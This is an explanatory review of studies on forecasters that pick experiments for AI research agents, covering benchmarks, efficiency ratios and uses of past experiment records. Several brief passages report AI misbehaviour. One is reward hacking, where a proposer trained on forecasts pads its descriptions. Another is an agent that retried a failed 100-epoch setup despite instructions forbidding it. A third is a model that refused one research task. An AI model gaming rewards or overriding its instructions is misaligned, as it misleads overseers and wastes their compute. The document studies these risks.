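Foster and colleagues ran a much larger test with AIRA-dojo, a Meta agent that also builds a tree and always extends the program with the best validation score. At each step the agent writes 15 candidates, and a forecaster picks one through a knockout of 14 comparisons. For each comparison, the forecaster reads both plans and both programs, along with as many earlier programs and their scores as fit in its input. The researchers prompt it to choose the candidate more likely to lead to the best score after several more rounds, and to disregard bugs that are easy to fix. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the candidates, so the gains could not have come from a stronger model judging them.

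The test used 20 tasks with text or tables from AIRS-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks come from published papers. Each version of the agent had ten searches per task, each lasting 24 hours on one GPU. To combine different metrics, the benchmark uses the distance *e* between a result and a perfect one:

score = log(*e*_worst / *e*) / log(*e*_worst / *e*_published)

The worst agent's result scores 0 and the best published result scores 1. If the worst agent makes errors on 40% of examples and the best published method on 5%, an agent with 10% errors scores 0.67. Halving the error rate always adds the same amount to the score, which is one third in this example.

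| How the agent chose among the 15 | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Forecast from plans, code and earlier results | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Forecast that also used pilot runs | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Ran all 15, kept the best validation score | 0.748 | – |
| Ran all 15, kept the best test score | 0.759 | – |

The last two rows are *oracles*, which show what perfect choices would achieve. They run every candidate, but only the chosen one's time counts towards the 24 hours, so no real agent could work this way. Choosing by forecast gave 42% and 70% of the validation-score oracle's gain over random choice.

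Even the oracles, which chose flawlessly among 15 candidates, raised the score by only 0.064 to 0.075. Any further gain would have to come from better candidates, a better tree search, or more time. For an agent of this kind, saving about nine of 24 hours may matter more than the higher final score.

The nine-hour budget excludes the time the language model spends making forecasts. Without pilot runs, forecasting took 0.66 hours per search, and subtracting that from the budget lowers the final score from 0.711 to 0.708. Pilot runs do count against the budget, so the version with them improved slowly at first and only later overtook the version without them.

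### A narrow margin

To test whether the gains could be luck, Foster and colleagues estimated how often a search with forecasts beats one without them on the same task. They found 59.2% for the simpler forecaster and 59.1% for the one with pilot runs, where 50% would mean no difference. The 95% intervals start at 50.7% and 50.2%, so both results are barely statistically significant, and neither would pass the usual threshold after a correction for testing two forecasters. The calculation keeps the 20 tasks fixed, so it accounts for chance differences between searches but not for the choice of tasks.

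The forecaster with pilot runs had the higher average score but did not win more often, so its advantage must come from winning by more, or losing by less, on some tasks.

Foster and colleagues also measured how far each search's chosen candidates scored above the average of the 15 they were chosen from. Searches with better choices finished with better scores (a correlation of 0.55), as we would expect if good choices caused the gains. However, the correlation pools searches with and without a forecaster, so part of it just reflects the difference between those groups.

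They also report two record results. An agent using pilot runs reached 94.1% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, compared with 90.4% for the best earlier agent. An agent using the simpler forecaster reached 95.7% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the published best was 94.2%. Both results are the best of many searches, so they are better evidence of what the whole system can do than of what the forecaster contributes.

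### What pilot runs add

A 24-hour search on 20 tasks with ten repeats takes 200 GPUs for a day. To develop their forecasters with less compute, Foster and colleagues used 1,000 stored pairs of candidates from earlier searches on 40 other tasks, which involved images, video or audio. GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 64.7% of the pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each did so in 67.4%. A majority vote of the three models was right in 68.0%. When Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision using all three models' arguments, it was right in 69.4%, but that is only about 20 pairs more than the best single model and could be chance.

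Pilot runs helped far more. With GPT-5 as the forecaster, accuracy rose 14 points to 78.5% with a five-minute limit, and reached 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Five minutes of testing raises the correlation between forecast and true score from about 0.44 to 0.78 by the formula in the previous section, though both figures are too high because the stored pairs exclude near-ties.

During a pilot, an agent tests reduced versions of the candidates. It may use less data, stop early, or replace a group of averaged models with a single one. It then submits a written summary to a language model, which either proposes the most useful next experiment or ends the pilot. In a final call, the model picks the winner from all the summaries.

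By default, the agents stopped too early, with much of their time unused. The system therefore gives them a false deadline of 45 minutes, when the real limit is five. Removing the false deadline or the feedback between experiments lowered accuracy, and removing the GPU lowered it considerably.

Pilots on the full data predicted the winner better than pilots on a sample. Splitting the data several ways normally gives a more reliable score, but it did not help here because the extra runs often hit the time limit. Pilots were much less accurate when they dropped data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples) or the schedule that changes the learning rate during training, possibly because a candidate's advantage can lie in the part left out. However, the agents chose their own shortcuts and may have cut more from tasks that were harder to test.

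### A bias in the stored labels

Foster and colleagues label each stored pair by which candidate led to the best test score, counting all the later programs that grew out of it, rather than by which scored higher when it ran. They chose this label because an idea with a weak first version can still lead to the better result.

The earlier searches always extended the program with the highest validation score, which can bias the labels. Suppose two candidates have equal potential, but by luck one scores 0.60 and the other 0.58. The search might then build twenty more versions of the first and none of the second. If the best of those twenty reached 0.70, the first idea would be labeled the clear winner even though it was no better. A forecaster would then get credit for guessing which candidate had the higher first score, not for recognizing long-term potential.

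Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias and base their main claims on the live searches. The bias probably also makes pilot runs look more useful than they are, since a pilot directly estimates the first score. That may be one reason pilots added 14 points on the stored pairs but only 0.018 to the final score in live searches. Other reasons are that the live searches used a weaker model and that every pilot took time away from the search.

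### Choosing experiments as well as an expert

Forecasting which candidate will win is only part of choosing experiments well. *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn's October 2026 benchmark, also measures the other parts, including what a researcher learns from each result. It has eight secret tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task, not used in the benchmark, in which the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

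The model under test describes each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports the result. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU, and the model under test receives scores on the validation set but not on the final test set.

For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same conditions, with the same model writing their code. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the standard.

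The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone lowers the figure only to 2.25. The estimates for Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) are also above 1, but their intervals include 1.

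The comparison is strict because it sets a model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt, but the tasks favor the model by giving quick and reliable scores, which many research problems do not. Claude Opus 5.5 also gained more in speed than in quality. By the end of the 40 hours, its improvement over a naive solution was 14% larger than the expert's.

### Forecasting scores during a search

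*TasteVal* includes a separate forecasting test with 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts by models and people on four of the tasks. The forecaster reads the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. It then predicts the new validation score. The test leaves out failed experiments and descriptions that refer to other experiments.

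The measure of error is

error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores,

with a maximum of 2 for any one experiment. If the scores in an attempt have been changing by 0.02 each time and a forecast is off by 0.01, the error is 0.5. Repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each showed that random variation alone causes an average error of at least 0.211. The true minimum is probably higher, because the repeats did not include differences in how the coding model might implement the same description.

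The best recent models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this minimum, so their error is roughly 0.41. They have closed about 43% of the gap if the baseline is instead the better rule of repeating the best score so far.

Forecasting error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, but over the last year the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months. Better score forecasts therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the rise in efficiency. The models may have improved more at proposing good experiments or at learning from the results.

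One variant provides weak evidence that deliberate forecasting helps. Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often used this time to write numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. This variant was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard version, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. It also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not be due to the predictions.

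### Good ideas that never run

A filter's wrong rejections normally go unnoticed, but Foster and colleagues built oracles that ran every candidate, so the effect of such mistakes can be estimated. Choosing with pilot runs gave a final score only 0.019 below the validation-score oracle's, so wrong rejections lowered the score little on those tasks.

That reassurance applies only to ideas that score well immediately. The oracle picks the candidate with the best immediate score, so it would also reject an idea that needs several rounds of work before it beats the alternatives. A new kind of model often starts out worse than a well-tuned old one, so both the oracle and the forecaster could reject it even if they were right about its first score.

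An agent can also reject good ideas by drawing too broad a lesson from failures. Ji and Ding tested a rule that compares two candidates and picks the one less similar to past failures. It was right on 52.4% of the 145 pairs where it produced an answer, about the same as guessing. In one of their searches, lowering weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) from 0.2 to 0.15 failed, but raising it to 0.35 in three steps helped each time. A filter that rejected all further changes to weight decay after the failure would have blocked all three improvements. Families of changes that had also produced failures accounted for 87% of the changes their forecasting agent kept.

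Guided searches may also miss some of the best results. On a time-series forecasting task, Ji and Ding's full system reduced the error by 54.0% on average, compared with 40.1% for the ordinary, unguided loop, and its five results were much closer together. But the best of all ten searches was unguided and reduced the error by 59.9%. One search is weak evidence, but a filter that removes long shots along with bad ideas would produce this pattern.

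These studies provide little evidence about truly original ideas, because the agents hardly propose any. *TasteVal* had a language model check 540 final submissions from 18 models against the literature, and it found none with a new major component. The experts' submissions had no new major components either, so the lack of originality may reflect the tasks and the 40-hour limit as much as the models.

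### Overconfidence late in a search

Research agents find the easy improvements first. Ji and Ding studied public logs of an agent that tries to improve the code behind published papers. They found that 70% of its changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A good forecast is worth more in the later rounds, because most changes tried then don't help.

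They built 366 pairs of changes from these logs, covering 39 tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same version of the program and only one improved it. Three language models judged each pair in both orders. The table adds the average accuracy over the two orders, calculated from the published figures.

| Stage of the search, and what the model saw | Same choice in both orders | Consistent choices that were right | Average accuracy |
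|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no record of past attempts | 76% | 82.8% | 75% |
| After three or more successes, no record | 85% | 56.9% | 56% |
| After three or more successes, with similar past attempts and their results | 77% | 83.5% | 76% |

Without a record of past attempts, the models became less accurate as the search went on, but more often gave the same answer in both orders. Ji and Ding call this the *confidence cliff*, although the study measured consistency rather than how confident the models said they were. An agent that treats consistency as a sign of reliability would trust the later forecasts more, even though they were little better than guesses.

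The last row of the table shows that late pairs became predictable again once the models could see what the agent had already tried. That could not happen if late pairs were harder to predict because their gains were so small that noise mostly decided the winner.

But the late group seems to be small. The rule about past failures gave an answer on only 23 late pairs, even though most searches would have had some failures on record by then. If the group has about 40 pairs, each pair with a consistent answer counts for about three percentage points. The fall from 82.8% to 56.9% would still be hard to explain by chance, but its size would be very uncertain. The difference between showing selected past attempts (83.5%) and a written summary of the whole history (80.9%) would be less than one pair.

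In live searches, the agent with both forecasts and a record of its own attempts lowered nanochat's error by 10.7%, compared with 8.4% for forecasts alone. It was ahead in all five searches. On image classification, it raised accuracy by 2.9%, compared with 2.1% for the ordinary loop, and it matched that loop's final result after 54 experiments instead of 100. These budgets count training runs but not the 20 model calls needed at every step to compare each pair of five candidates in both orders.

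### When the forecast becomes the reward

In all these agents, the forecaster only filters ideas. Zheng and colleagues suggest also using its predictions as a reward to train the model that proposes the ideas. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and predicting a result is faster than running the experiment. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* already trains an agent on predicted outcomes.

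Training risks reinforcing whatever raises the forecast, even when the forecast is wrong. For example, a model rewarded by one of the trained versions of Qwen3 that favour longer ideas could raise its reward by padding its descriptions. The forecaster's accuracy on old pairs would not reveal the problem, because the people and agents who wrote those ideas were not trying to raise its forecasts.

Using a forecast as a filter carries a milder version of this risk. The filter picks the candidates the forecaster rates highest, which tend to include ones it overrates, but the proposing model does not learn to produce more of them. The results for FOREAGENT and AIRA-dojo are therefore weak evidence that a forecast is safe to use as a reward. Foster and colleagues mention a related argument that a fixed reward for coding agents can stop distinguishing good work from bad as the agents improve.

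### How far real runs correct the errors

The usual reply to these worries is that the agent still runs real experiments, which is largely true for overrated ideas. FOREAGENT, AIRA-dojo and Ji and Ding's agent all run a candidate before building on it, so a bad forecast wastes a run, but the agent doesn't accept a bad program on the forecast alone.

Real results also seem to improve later forecasts. On the stored pairs, the forecaster was more accurate when Foster and colleagues showed it more of the earlier programs and their scores. Forecasts whose reasoning cited five or more measured scores were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for those that cited none. This second comparison is weaker evidence, since the model may cite more scores on pairs where the earlier results make the answer obvious.

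The recovery from 56.9% to 83.5% accuracy in Ji and Ding's late pairs is the most striking support for the reply, but about three quarters of it did not depend on telling the models the results of past attempts. Models that saw similar past attempts without being told which had worked reached 77.5%. Adding the results raised accuracy by six points, perhaps two pairs. The models may have worked out some of the results for themselves, because they also saw the current state of the program.

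In a *TasteVal* experiment on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn instead removed the feedback by hiding the validation set and its scores from the models. They told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Such falls would be expected if the reply is right, but with four tasks neither is statistically significant.

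Real scores can also mislead. The strongest experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that mistakes a lucky run for progress will build on it and pass the mistake to its forecaster as evidence.

No evidence yet supports the reply for good ideas that the forecaster rejects. Testing it would require random runs like those described in the previous section. Ji and Ding's 20 searches with a forecaster used 2,000 runs in total. If one in ten of those runs had tested a randomly chosen rejected idea, the 200 results would have been enough to estimate the share of rejected ideas that would have worked to within about seven percentage points.

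## Improving predictions with results from earlier experiments

An agent's own log covers a single search, but a laboratory may have results from thousands of earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues used the 2,653 Amazon experiments to measure how much such results improve a forecast. The experiments come from nine *settings*, each with its own model, data, computing budget and test. Five settings train small standard language models from scratch, and a sixth trains a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Two more improve an existing model's mathematics or programming, and the last speeds up text generation.

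Each setting has a reference recipe. A record describes the setting, a change to its recipe and the resulting gain or loss. Claude Opus 5 read a new change and predicted its gain under one of three conditions. With *no records*, it saw only the setting and the change. With *same-setting records*, it also read between 34 and 536 results of other changes to the same recipe. With *other-setting records*, it instead read 244 results from four other settings. Wang and colleagues removed the test changes and their near-duplicates from these, so the model could not look up how the same change had performed elsewhere. All the records were in the prompt, and the model had no extra training.

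The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose we rank *n* changes by predicted gain and again by measured gain, and call the difference between a change's two ranks *d*. If there are no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

With four changes, a forecaster that swaps the top two and gets the others right scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

### Records with and without general knowledge

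Two simple statistical methods used the same records as the language model. *Nearest neighbors* finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain, and *ridge regression* predicts the gain by fitting a weighted sum of a change's features. Neither uses any other information about machine learning, so their results show how useful the records are on their own. Each row of the table shows rank correlations averaged over five settings.

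| Source of records | Claude, no records | Nearest neighbors | Ridge regression | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Other settings | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

When the records came from the same setting, they were slightly more useful alone than general knowledge alone, and the two together were much better than either. When the records came from other settings, the simple methods did worse than Claude did without any records. Records from other settings helped only a forecaster that could work out how they applied.

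Under the normal model used earlier for choosing among many ideas, records from the same setting would raise accuracy on random pairs from about 68% to 79%, and records from other settings would raise it from about 72% to 77%. These gains are not directly comparable because the two rows cover different settings. Only OLMo3-100M appears in both. In that setting, records from the same setting raised the rank correlation from 0.62 to 0.90, and records from other settings raised it from 0.69 to 0.83 on a different set of changes.

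The evidence for transfer between settings is also weaker. The rank correlation rose in all five settings, but in two of them the 95% interval for the increase includes zero. All five involve training small language models from scratch, and two use different sizes of the same model. Nobody has yet shown that records of this kind help to predict the results of, say, reinforcement learning experiments.

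### When similar experiments point the wrong way

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Wang and colleagues describe a variant of Muon that was a candidate in the Nanochat setting. Most similar changes had improved the model in the other settings, so the nearest-neighbor method predicted that the variant would improve it by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The variant instead made the model worse by 0.036 bits per byte.

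Gains are measured relative to the reference recipe, and nanochat's already used Muon. A recipe that starts with a different optimizer can gain from switching to Muon, but in nanochat the variant could only replace a version of Muon that already worked well. Claude, without records of earlier experiments, predicted a loss of 0.035, which was almost exactly right.

Wang and colleagues don't report what Claude predicted for this variant after reading the misleading records, so the case isn't evidence that a language model would avoid being misled by them. Across all the Nanochat changes, however, records from other settings raised Claude's rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.71. Nearest neighbors scored −0.17 and chose worse experiments than random selection would have. A record that Muon helped is therefore of little use unless it includes the recipe Muon was tested against.

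### A better model or more reasoning

In the OLMo3-100M setting, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 13 language models. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with 320 records from the same setting. The weakest model with records, Mistral-Large-3, slightly outperformed the strongest without them, Claude Opus 5. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89.

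The choice of model still matters when the records are available. On the same records and test changes, nearest neighbors scored 0.78 and ridge regression 0.67, so Mistral-Large-3 used the evidence less well than two methods with no knowledge of the field. The gap between the best and worst models with records was 0.26, nearly as large as the gain in Claude's score from adding them.

Reasoning may matter more elsewhere, since more effort did improve the strongest models' forecasts in the Kaggle experiments that Bansal and colleagues ran.

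### Choosing three experiments out of sixteen

Better rankings led to better choices. The table shows how much lower regret was when Claude chose three of sixteen changes than when three were chosen at random. Regret is again the gap between the best change available and the best one chosen.

| Setting | Same-setting records | Rank correlation without, with | Fall in regret without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
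| Small language model, OLMo3-100M | 320 | 0.62, 0.90 | 79%, 95% |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46, 0.78 | 71%, 96% |
| Mathematics | 180 | 0.43, 0.70 | 45%, 67% |
| Programming | 34 | 0.48, 0.62 | 47%, 80% |
| Faster text generation | 457 | 0.54, 0.88 | 16%, 41% |

Even 34 records of earlier experiments helped in programming, where experiments cost the most. In the text generation setting, nearest neighbors reduced regret by 62%, more than Claude did, although its rank correlation was much lower than Claude's. Again, ranking all the candidates well did not mean finding the best ones.

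Records of experiments in other settings roughly halved the average regret, from 0.0025 to 0.0012 bits per byte. Random choice had a regret of 0.0111, so general knowledge alone had already removed 77% of it, and the records raised this to 89%. The further reduction of 0.0013 is small in absolute terms, about a quarter of the standard deviation between runs of the same reference recipe with different random seeds. Each record comes from a single run, so which of the top few changes counted as the best may have been due to chance.

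Forecasting itself is cheap by comparison. Scoring sixteen candidates cost about $6.30, or 5% of the price of one typical experiment.

### Over several rounds

Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer search on OLMo3-100M. Sixteen new changes became available in each of eight rounds, and the forecaster chose three from these and any left over from earlier rounds. It could see the results of its earlier choices. Starting with 244 same-setting records raised the best gain found by 15.8% on average, compared with 11.6% for 244 other-setting records.

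These averages come from five simulated searches, each using 128 changes from the same pool of 231. Any two searches would share about 71 changes, so the five are far from independent. The changes were also fixed in advance, whereas a real agent would propose new ones in response to its results.

The budget of 24 experiments doesn't include the 244 earlier experiments that produced the records. At the average for this setting, the 244 take about 4,400 GPU-hours and the 24 new ones about 430. The records are valuable because the earlier experiments have already been run, since nobody would run 244 experiments just to choose 24 new ones more effectively.

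Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, found a less lasting benefit from memory. Five agents worked through series of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. Each agent was tested with memory, keeping its files and conversation from task to task, and without it, starting afresh each time. After a quarter of the time allowed, the agents with memory were 24 points ahead on a 100-point scale. By the deadline their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

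Part of the early lead came from a faster start. One agent, Kimi K3, submitted its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with a memory than without one, and the usual time limit was 30 minutes. Giving agents relevant written lessons from earlier tasks changed how they searched but did not consistently improve their final results.

The difference from the Amazon result may come from how much time or compute each experiment takes. An agent that can try many solutions in half an hour has time to rediscover results it no longer has on record, while one that can run only 24 of 128 candidates has to choose well. If so, records are most useful when experiments are slow or need a lot of compute, which is also when records are hardest to collect.

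### Records an agent doesn't use

An agent can also ignore its records. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although this had failed before and the agent's written instructions said not to test it again. The agent justified each new attempt by deciding that circumstances had changed.

In *LabBook* (2026), putting every earlier program and its score in the agent's prompt more than doubled the cost without improving the overall result. The proposed system instead keeps a short running summary and looks up individual experiments as needed. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) suggests that having the records matters more than distilling lessons from them. Removing the library of past experiments lowered its agent's overall score from 0.674 to 0.506, while replacing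 the distilled lessons with the original records lowered it only to 0.649.

### A change the early curve doesn't show

General knowledge can be enough when a description states clearly what changed and the effect is large. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* trained 72 versions of a small language model for 500 steps each. In half of them, a code change froze the embeddings, the part of the network that turns words into numbers, from step 150. The forecasters saw only the first 100 steps of each run, so the curves they saw contained no sign of the change.

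Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each picked the run with the lower final error in all 36 pairs that differed only in that change. Picking whichever run was ahead at step 100 was right 46% of the time. The models made these forecasts during training, not before implementation, but the part of the run they were shown did not help them choose between the two versions of the code.

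Always choosing the run without the change would also get all 36 pairs right, so the researchers trained another 72 runs. In some of the new pairs, both runs froze the embeddings at step 50, and the change was to release them at step 150. The change hurt in 18 of the new pairs and helped in the other 18, so always making the same choice would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 right and Claude Opus 5 got 35. Without the descriptions, both models scored close to chance.

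This is good evidence that the models understood the change, but its effect was easy to predict because it moved the final error by at least eleven times the standard deviation between seeds. The researchers had first tried eight changes to the normal recipe, but none improved it by the margin they had set, so they created a helpful change by removing a handicap. Choosing between promising ideas usually requires predicting much smaller effects.

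The models were less accurate at predicting the effect of the length of the *cooldown*, the last part of training, when the learning rate falls. A longer cooldown reduced the final error slightly on average. Given the recipes and early curves, Claude Opus 5 was right on 77% of the 33 pairs with a clear difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on only 24%, which is worse than chance, because it predicted that a longer cooldown would increase the error.

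Predictions were more accurate with a few local results. A simple rule fitted to 12 earlier runs, with access to the code change, put only 4% of pairs in the first 72-run experiment in the wrong order. GPT-5.6 Sol's numerical forecasts, made from descriptions without those runs, put 21% in the wrong order. The 12 runs were very similar to the test runs, so 4% is about the lowest error rate to expect from using local results.

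### Laboratory logs and published papers

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* also includes a small comparison of the two sources. On 50 questions, the models predicted the rest of a training curve from its first fifth, with different kinds of help:

| Extra help | Average error, Claude Opus 5 | Average error, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.192 |
| Tools and a search of papers and public code | 0.139 | 0.216 |
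| Complete curves of two to five related runs | 0.116 | 0.107 |

The related runs, which came from the same project but tested other settings, reduced the error by 24% for Claude and 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while searching did little or nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to published work because the code search answered only about one query in eight. In the study by Wen and colleagues, full papers did help GPT-4.1 compare ideas.

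In a larger test with 125 questions, giving GPT-5.6 Sol three similar runs from a database of 1,726 reduced its error by 39%. With a database of 17 runs, the error fell by only about 10%, probably because the database rarely contained a close match. Even with the full database, the similar runs more than doubled the error on at least one question in ten.

Papers also leave out most failures. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in this review, 93% of the articles claimed to beat standard methods and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Lee argues that language models trained on such a literature will overestimate how often ideas work, but does not test this with an experiment.

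The Muon case suggests why unreported failures matter. A paper about an optimizer normally reports a gain over an older one. A laboratory that has already adopted the optimizer needs to know which further changes made its own recipe worse, and that information is usually only in its logs.

Chemistry offers some direct evidence that failed experiments are useful for prediction. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the products of chemical reactions. Adding failed reactions to the training data improved its predictions when there were as few as 20 successful reactions and at least 40 times as many failed ones.

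Wang and colleagues recommend keeping experiments that brought no improvement, but they did not measure how much those experiments contributed to the forecasts. They could test this with their existing records by removing every change that made a model worse and repeating the forecasts. If accuracy fell further than it did after removing the same number of records at random, that would suggest the failed changes are more useful for forecasting than an average record.

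Better forecasts could favor organizations with large archives of past experiments, though that advantage depends on who shares their logs. The training runs in the *Tea Leaves* database were all public, and fewer than a thousand public runs were enough to train a two-billion-parameter model to match Claude Opus 5 at predicting how the error falls during training. The same training did not work for predicting rewards in reinforcement learning, where the small model did worse than repeating the last value it had seen.
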